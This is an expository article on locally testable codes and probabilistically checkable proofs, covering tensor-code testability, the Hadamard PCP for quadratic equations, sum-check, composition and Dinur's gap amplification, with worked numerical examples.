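To prove that the test works, Dinur and colleagues try to repair the string. They show that the repair either succeeds with few changes or gets stuck, which can happen only if many tests fail.

1. Replace the table at every point with the nearest valid table. Tables that passed the test stay as they are.
2. Call an edge disputed if the tables at its two ends now disagree on the row or column they share. Two unchanged tables always agree, because both are copied from the same string. Every disputed edge therefore has at least one end where the test failed, and at most a share 2γ of all edges are disputed.
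3. If replacing a point's table with another valid one would reduce the number of disputed edges, make the replacement. Repeat until no such point is left. Each replacement removes at least one dispute, so the process must stop.

If no disputes remain, all the tables fit together into one codeword. The process can't have made more replacements than there were disputes at the start, so the codeword is close to the original string. The distance between them is at most 4(1 + |A| + |B|)γ, or 84γ when A and B have ten elements each.

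If disputes remain, they must be common. The tables at the two ends of a disputed edge contain different codewords of the small code in the row they share, so they disagree on at least a fraction d of the squares along that edge. In each of those squares, at least one of the other three edges must also be disputed, because if the tables agreed across all three, the two ends would agree as well.

The tensor code makes the disputes spread further. When many edges at one point are disputed, the tables of its neighbours must also disagree with one another. If those tables mostly agreed, their rows and columns would nearly fit together into a valid table, and replacing the point's own table with that one would remove disputes, so the process would not have stopped.

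So a short random walk that starts on a disputed edge ends on another disputed edge with at least a fixed probability. In a graph with good expansion, walks soon leave any small set of edges, so the disputed edges must be at least a fixed share of all edges. The process only removed disputes, so at least as many existed at the start, and the original string failed at least a fixed share of the tests. Since δ is never more than 1, γ ≥ κδ then holds for a small enough κ. In an ordinary LDPC code, a broken check need not cause any other check to fail, so this argument doesn't apply.

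"Constant" here means only that the numbers don't grow with the length of the code. For rate 1/2, the formulas in the paper guarantee a distance of only about 10^−305, and the test reads more than 10^1,600 bits. The proof needs these values, but codes of this kind may do much better. A known conversion raises the distance to about 11% at the same rate, but multiplies the number of bits read by another constant.

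### The second construction and later work

Panteleev and Kalachev (2021), in *Asymptotically Good Quantum and Locally Testable Classical LDPC Codes*, approached the problem from quantum computing, where codes protect fragile quantum states. They combined two expander codes using a group in which the order of multiplication matters. Their small codes need a property similar to the one that makes tables testable, and they proved that a random pair of codes very probably has it. Their locally testable codes work over any finite field and can have any rate below 1/2, while those of Dinur and colleagues use bits and can have any rate below 1. The paper also gave the first quantum LDPC codes with both constant rate and constant relative distance. Breuckmann and Eberhardt had already described the arrangement of squares in work on quantum codes, but had not proved local testability.

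In 2022, Lin and Hsieh built more testable codes from lossless expanders, graphs in which small sets of vertices have almost as many neighbours as possible. This let them use the same argument for testable codes and quantum codes.

More recent work reduces the number of bits each check reads. *Sensitivity Lower Bounds via Locally Testable Codes* (2026) starts from the code on squares and replaces the test of a whole table with single parity checks. It splits each long check into short ones by adding new bits to the codeword. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 0 becomes x₁ + x₂ + y = 0 and y + x₃ + x₄ = 0. The resulting code has constant rate, distance and detection probability, and each check reads only three bits, as in the linearity test. *Stability Dichotomies for Boolean Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) states a similar result for codewords that contain the message unencoded. Neither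 paper gives a value for the detection probability, so a verifier could still need a very large number of three-bit checks.

Local testability has been harder to obtain for quantum codes. Dinur, Lin and Vidick constructed testable quantum codes in 2024, but with an overhead that grows as a power of log n. *Asymptotically Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes* (2026) claims to remove that growth. Cohen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by assuming that there are four-dimensional relatives of the arrangement of squares with very strong expansion, but nobody yet knows whether these exist.

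The constructions of 2021 haven't yet led to equally short PCPs. A codeword test accepts any valid encoding, even of a falsehood, whereas a PCP verifier must establish that the encoded message proves the claim. Whether PCPs can have length proportional to that of the original proof is, according to Cohen and colleagues, one of the central open problems of complexity theory.

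## How a PCP encodes a proof

A PCP verifier reads the whole claim but only a few symbols of the proof. The PCP theorem establishes how few are enough for every claim in NP. Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra came close to proving it in 1992. Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy completed the proof the same year and published the full version as *Proof verification and the hardness of approximation problems* (1998). For a claim of length n, the verifier uses a number of random bits proportional to log n and reads a constant number of bits from the proof, and the following two statements hold.

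- If the claim is true, some proof passes every check.
- If the claim is false, every string that a prover could supply fails at least half of the checks.

"Constant" means that the number of bits stays the same however long the claim is. *The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, suggests 100 as an example. The limit on random bits keeps the proof to a reasonable length. Suppose the claim has n = 1,000 symbols and the verifier uses 30 random bits, about three times log n. Those bits select one of 2^30, or about a billion, possible checks. If each check reads 100 bits, all the checks together read at most about 107 billion positions, so the proof never needs to be longer than that. In general, a verifier that uses r random bits and reads q bits of the proof needs a proof of at most 2^r × q bits, which is polynomial in n when r is proportional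 to log n.

Earlier verifiers read more bits. In the version that Arora and Safra proved, the number grew slightly faster than the square root of log n. They also showed that the random bits and the bits read can't both grow more slowly than log n unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, which hardly anyone believes.

The theorem covers all possible strings. If a claim is false, at least half of the checks will fail whatever symbols the liar writes, even if he follows no encoding procedure. A common paraphrase, that one lie in a proof corrupts a fixed share of an otherwise true text, is wrong because a false claim has no true text to corrupt.

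The paraphrase probably comes from error-correcting codes, where changing one bit of the message changes a large share of the codeword. That happens when someone encodes the changed message properly, which a liar doesn't have to do. The paraphrase also overstates the theorem, which guarantees nothing about a bad proof of a true claim. A PCP tests whether the claim is true, so its definition allows a verifier to accept such a proof.

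### Turning logic into equations

Most PCPs begin with arithmetisation, which rewrites logical conditions as polynomial equations. Take the condition "x or y or not z", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It fails only when x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1, and those are the only values for which (1 − x)(1 − y)z equals 1. The condition therefore becomes the equation

(1 − x)(1 − y)z = 0.

Over bits, where subtraction is the same as addition, this multiplies out to z + xz + yz + xyz = 0. The last term has three factors. To reduce it to two, we add a variable w and the equation w + xy = 0, so the condition becomes z + xz + yz + wz = 0. Doing this for every condition turns the formula into a system of quadratic equations that has a solution exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

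The reduction can't go further, to linear equations, because eliminating one variable at a time solves those quickly. A quick, general way of turning quadratic equations into linear ones would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

Arithmetisation needs every step of the computation written out as logic, so it can't handle a step that consists of asking a person for an opinion.

### One table and three tests

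Katz (2008), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, gives a complete PCP for quadratic equations over bits. It is far too long for practical use, but its verifier reads only 11 bits per round, and the proof of the PCP theorem uses it as a component. It can be followed on a system of three equations in two unknown bits:

1. u₁u₂ = 0
2. u₁ + u₂ = 0
3. u₁ = 1

Any two of these equations have a common solution, but all three have none, because the last two force both bits to be 1, which makes their product 1 instead of 0. So a prover who claims that the system has a solution is lying.

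If the system is solvable, the honest prover takes a solution u and computes every product of two of its bits, here u₁u₁, u₁u₂, u₂u₁ and u₂u₂. He then writes down the Hadamard codeword of these products, which lists the sum of every subset of them. Four products give 16 sums, and each position has a four-digit label showing which products are in its sum. For example, the label 1100 stands for u₁u₁ + u₁u₂. Since a bit times itself is the same bit, the positions whose labels use only u₁u₁ and u₂u₂ contain the Hadamard codeword of u.

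The verifier runs three tests and accepts if all three pass.

**Linearity.** She runs the three-bit BLR test to check that the table is close to some Hadamard codeword.

**Consistency.** She checks that the entries used as products really are products. She picks two random strings x and y, each with one bit per unknown, and uses the identity

(x₁u₁ + x₂u₂)(y₁u₁ + y₂u₂) = x₁y₁u₁u₁ + x₁y₂u₁u₂ + x₂y₁u₂u₁ + x₂y₂u₂u₂.

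Each bracket on the left is one entry of the table, and so is the whole right-hand side. She looks up each of the three entries by self-correction, which takes two readings, so she reads six bits in this test.

**Equations.** She tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the equations that come up heads. She then looks up the left-hand side of the total by self-correction, which takes two more readings. If equations 1 and 3 come up heads, the total is u₁u₂ + u₁ = 1, so the entry at label 1100 should be 1.

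Because the last test adds equations together, it can catch an assignment that breaks only one equation in a million. Once the coins for all the other equations have been tossed, including the broken equation changes whether the total holds, so exactly one of the two results of its coin exposes the error. Half of all possible totals therefore fail, however many equations there are and however few the assignment breaks.

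A similar argument supports the consistency test. Let M be the square grid of supposed products, and let D be the difference between M and the grid of real products of the encoded bits. The test fails when xDy = 1, where x multiplies the rows and y the columns. If D isn't zero everywhere, then Dy is nonzero for at least half of the choices of y. For each of those, half of the choices of x give xDy = 1, so the test fails with probability at least 1/4.

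### What happens to a liar

The prover who claims that the three equations have a solution can cheat by handing over either a valid encoding of an assignment that doesn't solve them or something that isn't a valid encoding.

Suppose the prover encodes u = 11, which satisfies the second and third equations and breaks the first. The linearity and consistency tests always pass, because the table is what an honest prover would write for that assignment. The equation test fails for the four of the eight possible totals that include the first equation. Other assignments do no better. For example, 01 breaks the second and third equations, and again exactly four totals fail.

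He might instead try to repair the table by flipping the entries at 0100, 0101, 1100 and 1101, the labels of the four failing totals. Every total would then pass if the verifier read it directly. But she uses self-correction, which reads the table at random positions, so the repair helps him only half of the time. A quarter of the table's entries now also differ from the codeword, and 37.5% of the linearity tests fail.

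A cleverer lie is to treat the products as unrelated to the bits. He pretends that u₁ = u₂ = 1 but u₁u₂ = u₂u₁ = 0, and writes a perfect Hadamard codeword of those four values. The linearity test always passes, and so does the equation test, because all three equations appear to hold. But the consistency test fails for six of the 16 choices of x and y.

| What the prover writes | Linearity test fails | Consistency test fails | Equation test fails |
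|---|---|---|---|
| Valid encoding of u = 11 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| The same table with four entries flipped | 37.5% | 21.9% | 25% |
| Codeword of u₁ = u₂ = 1 with both mixed products 0 | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |

He can improve on the last row by lying about u₁u₂ alone and leaving u₂u₁ at 1. The consistency test then fails for only four of the 16 choices (25%), the lowest share the argument allows.

For larger systems, a liar can also combine these methods with changes to a small fraction of the table's entries, which might make self-correction return a wrong value. Katz covers every possibility with three cases, using a distance of 1/48 from the nearest Hadamard codeword as the dividing line.

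- If the table is at least that far from every codeword, the linearity test fails with probability at least 1/48, because its failing share is at least the distance.
- If the table is closer than that to a codeword whose supposed products are wrong, the consistency test would fail with probability at least 1/4 on an undamaged table. Each of its six readings hits damage with probability at most 1/48, which leaves at least 1/4 − 6/48 = 1/8.
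- If the table is close to a valid encoding of an assignment, that assignment must break an equation, because the system has no solution. The equation test then fails with probability at least 1/2 − 2/48, or about 46%.

A false claim therefore fails each round with probability at least 1/48, whatever the prover writes. Thirty-three independent rounds, which read 363 bits in total, raise the probability of catching it to at least one half, as the PCP theorem requires. Katz doesn't try to find the best constants. Dividing the cases at 1/28 in the same argument raises the minimum probability per round to 1/28, so 20 rounds and 220 bits are enough, however many equations the system has.

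The weakness is the length of the table. With n unknowns, there are n² products and 2^(n²) sums of them, and the table holds one bit for each sum. Two unknowns need 16 bits, but 20 unknowns need 2^400, or about 10^120, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Checking a long input

The three tests establish that some solution exists. Often the verifier wants to check a particular string she already has, such as a long list of proposed values for the unknowns, and reading all of it may be too slow. A PCP of proximity lets her look up individual symbols in both the input and an accompanying proof, and every symbol she reads from either counts towards her limit. For a chosen distance δ, the requirements are as follows.

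- If the input is correct, some proof makes her accept with certainty.
- If the input differs from every correct input in more than a fraction δ of its positions, she rejects with at least a fixed probability, whatever the proof.

An input that is wrong but close to a correct one may pass or fail.

Katz gets such a proof by adding one more test to the table. The verifier picks a random unknown, reads its value in the list, computes the same bit from the table by self-correction, and compares the two. This takes three readings. If the table doesn't encode a solution, the earlier tests catch it. If the table does encode one, the list differs from that solution in more than a fraction δ of positions, so the comparison fails with probability at least δ − 2/48. For δ = 10%, that is at least 5.8%.

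A list of a million values with one error would nearly always pass, because it differs from a correct list in only one place. The holographic proofs of Babai and colleagues avoid this by requiring an encoded input. Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues dropped that requirement in *Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding* (2005). Their verifier takes an input in any format, such as a plain list of a network's connections, but it can reject only networks that are far from having the claimed property.

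A tester given only a string must read a number of bits proportional to its length to tell whether the string is close to a codeword of a random LDPC code. A suitable accompanying proof reduces this to a constant number of bits. Such a proof exists because a computer can quickly check whether a string belongs to the code, and every fast computation has a PCP of proximity.

### Polynomials in place of the Hadamard code

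Proof builders replace the Hadamard code with low-degree polynomials to reduce the proof's length from exponential to polynomial. Suppose a system has a million unknowns, arranged in a 100 by 100 by 100 cube like the earlier million-bit table. The prover writes the cube's low-degree extension A, which has about a trillion values over a field of 10,007 elements.

The verifier can use a line test to check that the table is close to a polynomial, and self-correction to read that polynomial's values. To test the equations, she picks three random field elements, multiplies each equation by a different product of their powers, with exponents from 0 to 99, and adds the results. If at least one equation is broken, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma shows that the combined equation still holds with probability at most 297/10,007, or about 3%. Tossing a coin for each of the million equations would take a million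 random bits, far more than a fixed multiple of log n.

The combined equation has the form

sum of all c(i, j)A(i)A(j) = c,

where i and j each run over the million points of the cube. (An extra unknown that always equals 1 takes care of terms with only one factor.) The sum has a trillion terms, but it adds up the values of a single polynomial P in six variables, three for i and three for j, with degree at most 198 in each. A method called the sum-check protocol can verify the total without adding up the terms.

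1. The proof supplies a polynomial p₁ in the first variable only, which should equal the sum of P over the other five. The verifier checks that p₁(0) + p₁(1) + … + p₁(99) equals the claimed total.
2. She picks a random field element r₁ and looks up the polynomial p₂ that the proof lists for that choice. It should equal the sum of P over the last four variables, with the first one set to r₁. She checks that its values from 0 to 99 add up to p₁(r₁).
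3. She goes on in this way until all six variables have random values. Then she compares p₆(r₆) with P at that point, which she can calculate from the coefficients of the equations and two values of A.

If the claimed total is wrong, the correct p₁ fails the first check, so the liar has to supply a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 198 agree at no more than 198 of the 10,007 field elements. Unless r₁ is one of those, his value for p₁(r₁) is wrong, and he has to lie about p₂ to cover it. The same argument applies in each later round, until his last value has to match a value of P that the verifier calculates herself. He escapes detection with probability at most 6 × 198/10,007, about 12%.

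The verifier reads six polynomials with 199 coefficients each. With the self-corrected values of A and one line test, this comes to roughly 2,000 numbers, compared with a million in the plain solution. But the prover has to write a separate list of polynomials for every combination of random choices, about 10^32 polynomials in all. This number is polynomial in the number of unknowns, but no computer could store that many.

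As the system grows, the verifier can use a cube with more dimensions and sides of length about log n. The length of the proof then stays below a fixed power of n, while the number of symbols she reads grows as a power of log n. Wu's *Probabilistically checkable proofs (III)* uses sum-check to build such a PCP for quadratic equations over any field.

### A proof about each check

Arora and Safra closed most of the gap between reading a power of log n symbols and reading a constant number with composition, in which a second PCP checks the work of the first verifier. After reading its symbols, the outer verifier runs a short computation to decide whether to accept. The claim that this computation would accept those symbols is also in NP, and it is much shorter than the original claim. The prover can therefore attach a PCP for it, which an inner verifier can check by reading far fewer symbols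 than the outer verifier would.

The prover attaches one inner proof for every check the outer verifier might make. The outer verifier uses logarithmically many random bits, so there are only polynomially many possible checks. It must choose all its positions before it reads anything, so that the symbols each inner proof is about are known in advance.

The Hadamard PCP makes a good inner proof, because its great length matters much less when the claim is very short. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, encoding the symbols of each outer check in this way brings the number of readings down to a constant. But if the outer check reads a power of log n symbols, the inner tables are still too long. The usual solution is to compose the polynomial PCP with another polynomial PCP first, which leaves checks that read only a power of log log n symbols. For n = 1,000,000, log n is about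 20 and log log n is about 4. A Hadamard table for 20 unknowns has 2^400 entries, while one for four unknowns has 65,536. (Real checks involve more unknowns than this, but for large enough n the tables stay shorter than n.)

Composition gives a dishonest prover a new way to cheat. Each inner proof could be a correct proof about symbols that look acceptable but aren't the ones in the outer proof, and different inner proofs could assume different values for the same symbol. The inner verifier therefore has to check the actual symbols without reading all of them. A PCP of proximity does this, but it only rejects strings that are far from every acceptable string. An outer check might fail because of a single wrong bit, which the inner verifier would probably miss.

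Ben-Sasson and colleagues solved this with what they call a robust PCP. For a false claim, the symbols that a typical outer check reads must differ in a fixed share of positions from anything the check would accept. One way to ensure this is to group the outer proof into large symbols, so that each check reads only a few, and write each symbol in an error-correcting code, so that correcting one symbol changes many bits. Suppose at least half of the outer checks read strings that differ from every acceptable string in more than 10% of positions, and the inner verifier rejects such strings at least half of the time. The combined verifier then rejects a false claim with probability at least one quarter, and reads only as many bits as the inner verifier does.

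Irit Dinur later found a different proof of the PCP theorem, which increases the share of failing checks step by step and relies much less on polynomials.

### How short the proof can be and how little the verifier can read

The original PCP theorem allows the proof's length to be any fixed power of n, and researchers have since brought it close to n. In 1994, Alexander Polishchuk and Daniel Spielman reduced it to n times a power of log n, but their verifier read about n^0.01 bits. In 2005, Ben-Sasson and colleagues reduced the number of bits read to a constant with a slightly longer proof, and asked whether a constant was possible at Polishchuk and Spielman's length. Dinur's proof gave such a PCP, but a false claim could still pass most of its checks. The standard way to lower the share of checks a false claim passes is to bundle many checks into one, which raises the proof's length to a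 higher power.

Bafna, Minzer and Vyas removed this drawback in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024). For any constant share of the checks, such as 1%, they construct proofs of length n(log n)^C in which each check reads two symbols and a false claim passes at most that share. Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz had achieved equally low shares in 2008 with longer proofs.

| Construction | Length of the proof | Reading per check | Largest share of checks a false claim can pass |
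|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic equations with the Hadamard code | 2^(n²) for n unknowns | 11 bits | 47/48 |
| PCP theorem, 1992 | a fixed power of n | a constant number of bits | 1/2 |
| Ben-Sasson and colleagues | n × exp((log n)^ε), for any ε > 0 | a constant number of bits | any chosen constant above 0 |
| Dinur | n × a power of log n | 2 symbols | a constant below 1 |
| Moshkovitz and Raz | n × 2^(constant × √log n) | 2 symbols | any chosen constant above 0, or a share that shrinks as n grows |
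| Bafna and colleagues | n × a power of log n | 2 symbols | any chosen constant above 0 |

Lengths like those in the last row are called quasi-linear. For a given share, the theorem guarantees only that some exponent C exists, and its size matters a great deal in practice. If C were 5, a claim of length 1,000,000 would need a proof about three million times as long. The alphabet of symbols also grows as the permitted share shrinks. *A Simple Sub-Polynomial Degree Coboundary Expander* (May 2026) still credits Bafna and colleagues with the first quasi-linear PCP of this kind, and contributes a more elementary construction of a PCP with a low passing share.

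Reading two symbols from a large alphabet differs from reading two bits. *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* points out that a verifier that reads only two bits can't accept every correct proof with certainty, while one that reads three can. A fast algorithm can decide whether a set of conditions on pairs of bits has a solution, so if two bits were enough, the same algorithm would solve every problem in NP.

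Johan Håstad showed that a verifier can check a proof by reading only three bits of it. The verifier adds the three bits and compares the sum with a bit it has calculated from the claim. For any small ε and δ above zero, a true claim has a proof that passes with probability at least 1 − ε, and every proof of a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2 + δ (lecture notes, Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, 2009). If ε and δ are both 0.1%, seven rounds read 21 bits and accept a false claim with probability at most about 0.8%. They also reject an honest prover's proof up to 0.7% of the time.

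Håstad's verifier has to allow that small chance of rejecting an honest prover. Each check is a linear equation in three bits of the proof. If every true claim had a proof that satisfied all the equations, anyone could find out whether a claim was true by solving its equations. The limit of one half is also unavoidable for checks of this form, because random bits satisfy half of the equations on average, so some string always satisfies at least half.

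The result also explains why approximate solutions can be so hard to find. Håstad (2002), in *Some optimal inapproximability results*, used it to study systems of equations with no exact solution. Even if some assignment satisfies 99.9% of the equations, no fast algorithm can be sure of finding one that satisfies noticeably more than half, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. The proofs in Håstad's original construction were polynomial in length but very long. Bafna and colleagues combined their own PCP with his method and obtained the same three-bit equations from proofs of quasi-linear length.

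## How gap amplification multiplies one violated constraint

The 1992 proof of the PCP theorem creates a large share of failing checks in one algebraic step, then reduces how much the verifier reads. In *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, Dinur (2007) starts with checks that read only two symbols each, and a liar may fail just one in a million of them. She then repeats a transformation that at least doubles the share of failing checks. According to University of Washington lecture notes, the original proof may have been 100 pages long and later versions about 30 dense pages, while Dinur's is about a dozen.

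### Constraint graphs and their gap

A constraint graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join pairs of them. Each vertex is a variable that takes a value from a fixed alphabet. Each edge has a constraint, which is a list of the pairs of values allowed at its two ends. In the map-colouring problem, the countries are the vertices, the three colours are the alphabet, and each border is an edge that allows the six ordered pairs of different colours.

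The gap of a constraint graph is the smallest share of its constraints that an assignment of values can violate. This is γ, the failing share of the best possible lie. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg have six borders with one another, and three colours can satisfy at most five of them, so the gap of that graph is 1/6. A satisfiable graph has a gap of 0. In an unsatisfiable graph with m constraints, every assignment violates at least one, so the gap is at least 1/m. It can be exactly 1/m, as in the map with a million borders and a single bad group of countries.

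A computer can turn any claim in NP into a constraint graph that is satisfiable exactly when the claim is true. Dinur's main theorem is that a computer can then turn this graph into a new one, in a reasonable amount of time, with these properties:

- the new graph is at most C times as large;
- if the old graph was satisfiable, so is the new one;
- if not, the new gap is at least twice the old gap, or at least a constant α if that is smaller.

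Neither C nor α depends on the size of the graph. The new graph also has a fixed alphabet, so the computer can apply the transformation again.

Suppose an unsatisfiable graph has m = 2^20 (1,048,576) constraints. The table shows the gap that repeated doubling guarantees while the gap is below α.

| Rounds | Gap | Random checks needed for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 4.8 million |
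| 5 | 1 in 32,768 | about 151,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,714 |
| 15 | 1 in 32 | 146 |

Twenty doublings would bring the gap to 2^20/2^20 = 1, which is more than α can be, so the gap must reach α within 20 rounds. If α were 1/4,096, only eight rounds would be needed. A verifier who then checked 2,839 random constraints would catch a liar at least half the time, as the PCP theorem requires.

After 20 rounds the graph has grown by a factor of at most C^20. If C were 2, that factor would be about a million, and the final graph would have about m² constraints. If C were 1,000, the factor would be 10^60, or about m^10. In general, log₂ m rounds multiply the size by m^(log₂ C), which is a fixed power of m. A transformation that squared the size in every round would produce a graph with m^(2^20) constraints.

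Starting with a larger gap saves rounds. Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan had already found short proofs that Dinur could convert into a constraint graph with a gap of 1 over a power of log n. If that gap is 1/400, nine doublings are enough instead of 20. The number of rounds then grows only as log log n, so the size grows by a factor of at most a power of log n. This gave Dinur PCPs of nearly linear length.

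### Preparing the graph

Each round begins by turning the graph into a regular expander. In a regular graph, every vertex has the same number of edges. An expander is a sparse graph in which any set of up to half the vertices has at least η times as many edges leaving it as it has vertices, for some fixed η above zero. A ring of a million vertices is not an expander, because an arc of half a million vertices has only two edges leaving it. In an expander of the same size with η = 1, any set of half a million vertices would have at least half a million edges leaving it.

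Some vertices may start with far more edges than others. A method by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis replaces each vertex with a cloud of copies, one per edge. A vertex with 1,000 edges becomes 1,000 copies, and each copy keeps one of the original constraints. A small expander connects the copies within each cloud, and each edge of the expander requires the two copies it joins to have the same value.

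A liar can give the copies different values to satisfy different neighbours, but this violates equality constraints between the copies. Suppose he makes 100 of the 1,000 copies red and the rest blue. If η is 1, at least 100 edges connect red copies to blue ones, and each violates its equality constraint. Making those copies red instead of blue can satisfy at most 100 more of the original constraints, so he can reduce the number of violated constraints by at most a constant factor.

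The last part of the preparation adds the edges of another expander to the whole graph. These edges accept every pair of values and only make the graph better connected. Each vertex also gets self-loops, edges from the vertex back to itself. The extra edges shrink the gap. If every vertex has four edges with real constraints and gains four expander edges and one self-loop, the gap can fall to 4/9 of its previous value.

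### Checking a whole walk with two readings

If the prover has written down a single assignment and the gap is small, a verifier who checks t random edges instead of one is almost t times as likely to find a violated edge.

A new constraint graph that tests t independently chosen edges at once would need a constraint for each of the m^t possible choices, where m is the number of edges in the original graph. *The Quantum PCP Conjecture* (2013) explains how random walks reduce this number. If every vertex has D edges, there are at most m × D^t walks of t steps. For m = 2^20, D = 10 and t = 3, that is about 10^9 constraints instead of 10^18. In an expander, random walks include violated edges nearly as often as independent choices do.

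A walk passes through many vertices, but a constraint can involve only two. Dinur solves this by storing more information at each vertex. *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Radhakrishnan and Sudan, 2006) presents a version in which the prover writes a list at each vertex, giving a value for every vertex within t steps. These values are called the vertex's opinions of its neighbours.

1. She starts at a random vertex a and follows random edges, stopping after each step with probability 1/t. The walk takes t steps on average and ends at a vertex b.
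2. She reads only the lists at a and b.
3. At every edge of the walk where both lists give values for both ends, she checks that the lists agree and that their values satisfy the constraint. She rejects if any edge fails.

Each possible walk becomes one edge of the new graph, joining a to b. The verifier accepts if a walk has not stopped after 5t steps, which keeps the number of walks finite. An honest prover copies all the lists from one satisfying assignment, so every walk passes.

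Suppose a liar claims to have coloured each vertex of a 1,001-vertex ring red or blue so that neighbours always have different colours. The number of vertices is odd, so every colouring violates at least one edge, and the gap is 1/1,001. A ring isn't an expander, but it makes the counting easy. We set t to 10 and consider only clockwise walks of exactly ten steps.

The liar no longer has to write down any violated constraint, because at each vertex he can list an alternating colouring of the 21 vertices within ten steps. But these colourings can't all match the whole way round the ring. If he lets them clash only between one pair of neighbouring vertices, ten walks cross between that pair, and the lists at each walk's two ends disagree. So 10 walks in 1,001 fail, compared with one edge in 1,001 before.

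He has a better trick if all walks have ten steps. He can make every list record its own vertex as red, its neighbours as blue, the next vertices as red, and so on. Lists ten steps apart then agree completely, so every walk passes. But lists nine steps apart disagree everywhere, so the random stopping rule defeats this trick by varying the number of steps. Dinur's original walks always take t steps, but some of those steps follow a self-loop and stay at the same vertex, which has much the same effect.

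### Turning clashing opinions into one assignment

On a larger graph, a liar could make the lists clash in far more complicated ways. The proof handles all of them by extracting a single assignment from the lists. Each vertex u gets the value that the lists at the ends of random walks starting at u most often give for it. These values form an ordinary assignment for the old graph, so the share of its edges they violate is at least the gap.

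When a walk crosses an edge from u to v that the popular values violate, the random stopping rule makes the walk's starting point a independent of its end point b. It also makes a distributed like the end of a random walk from u, and b like the end of one from v. With probability at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, a is close enough to u to have an opinion about its value, and the same bound holds for b and v. For simplicity, we assume that the list at a gives the popular value for u with the same probability, p, as the list at b gives the popular value for v.

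- With probability p², both lists give the popular values, which violate the constraint, so the test fails.
- No value for u is more common than the popular one, so the two lists disagree about u with probability at least 0.63 × (0.63 − p), and the test fails then too.

If p is 60%, the test fails at least 36% of the time because of the violated constraint. If p is 20%, it fails at least 27% of the time because the lists disagree. The liar does best when p is about 39%, where both bounds are about 15%. So he can't escape by making his lists inconsistent, because if they agree often enough to pass as consistent, the test catches the violated constraint. Radhakrishnan and Sudan's proof uses the slightly lower bound of 1/8.

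### Why the violations must not bunch together

On average, a walk of t steps crosses a number of violated edges equal to t times the gap, and fails at one eighth or more of them. But the average doesn't show how many walks fail. An average of 0.01 failing edges per walk could mean that 1% of walks fail at one edge each, or that 0.01% of walks fail at 100 edges each.

A liar would prefer the failures to be concentrated in a few walks. On a ring with a million edges, he might place 1,000 violated edges next to one another. A random edge then has a 0.1% chance of being violated. Even a 100-step walk that never turns back has only about a 0.11% chance of including a violated edge, because most walks that include one include many. A hundred independently chosen edges would have a 9.5% chance of including one.

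Expansion prevents this bunching. After a walk crosses a violated edge, its position soon becomes nearly random again, and the extra chance of meeting another violated edge shrinks by a constant factor with each step. To measure the effect, Radhakrishnan and Sudan count the failing edges on a walk, N, and use the inequality

share of walks that fail ≥ (average of N)² / (average of N²).

When 1% of walks fail at one edge each, both averages are 0.01, and the inequality gives 1%. When 0.01% of walks fail at 100 edges each, the average of N is still 0.01 but the average of N² is 1, which gives 0.01%. In an expander with d edges per vertex, the average of N² stays small enough to guarantee that

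new gap ≥ t × min(old gap, 1/t) / (512 × (1 + d²/η²)).

The gap therefore grows in proportion to t. At least half of the edges at each vertex are self-loops in this version, so η is at most d/2 and the expression in brackets is at least 5. As a result, the formula guarantees an increase only when t is above 2,560, and it never guarantees a gap larger than 1/2,560. Dinur analyzed only the middle part of each walk, about √t steps, and obtained a factor proportional to √t. Radhakrishnan proposed the random stopping rule, which makes the factor proportional to t.

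Better analysis could improve these constants, but Andrej Bogdanov showed in 2005 that graph powering, Dinur's name for this use of walks, can fail to raise the gap above 1/2. On the odd ring, for example, a liar can pass half of the checks. Each vertex has two alternating colourings of its surroundings. If the liar tosses a coin at each vertex to choose between them, the lists at the two ends of a walk agree at least half of the time on average, so some choice of lists must do at least that well. Longer walks don't help as long as no list reaches all the way round. *Agreement theorems for high dimensional expanders in the small soundness regime* (2023) attributes the failure to structures called covers. Going round the ring twice gives a cover with 2,002 vertices, which has a perfect colouring because 2,002 is even.

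### Shrinking the alphabet again

The whole list at a vertex counts as one symbol of the new graph. With ten edges per vertex and t = 10, a list can have up to 11^10 entries, or about 26 billion. Another round would make this enormous alphabet even larger, so each round ends with composition, in which an inner PCP checks each constraint using symbols from a small alphabet. Radhakrishnan and Sudan return to an alphabet of 16 symbols after every round, and Dinur returns to one of eight.

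The inner PCP can be extremely long, because the size of a single constraint doesn't depend on m. Dinur builds hers from the long code, which records the value of every yes-or-no function of the message. A five-bit message has 2^32 such functions, about 4.3 billion, and a ten-bit message has 2^1,024. Using the inner PCP multiplies the size of the graph by a constant, as the theorem allows, but the constant is too large for anyone to carry out the construction in this form.

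The inner PCP also reduces the gap, and this loss must not grow with the alphabet. According to Radhakrishnan and Sudan, a routine conversion of symbols with k bits each preserves only a fraction 1/(3 × 2^(2k+2)) of the gap. Longer walks need longer lists, which increase k, so the extra loss would quickly exceed the gain. A suitable inner PCP preserves the same fraction whatever the alphabet, so t can be made large enough to outweigh the total loss. Suppose the preparation preserves a tenth of the gap, the inner PCP preserves a hundredth, and the walks multiply the gap by t/5,000. With t = 10,000,000, the walks multiply the gap by 2,000, and the whole round doubles it.

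### What the proof takes for granted

The preparation and the walks require only a way to decide whether a pair of values is acceptable. The inner PCP also needs each constraint written explicitly in a form it can encode, such as a logical circuit. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Stade, 2026) extends the method to constraints on real numbers, such as x + y = z and xy = 1. The preparation and the walks carried over, but existing inner PCPs worked only for finite alphabets, so Stade had to design a new one. It uses a code whose test makes four readings and can pass strings far from every codeword, although a decoder can still recover the information the verifier needs from those strings.

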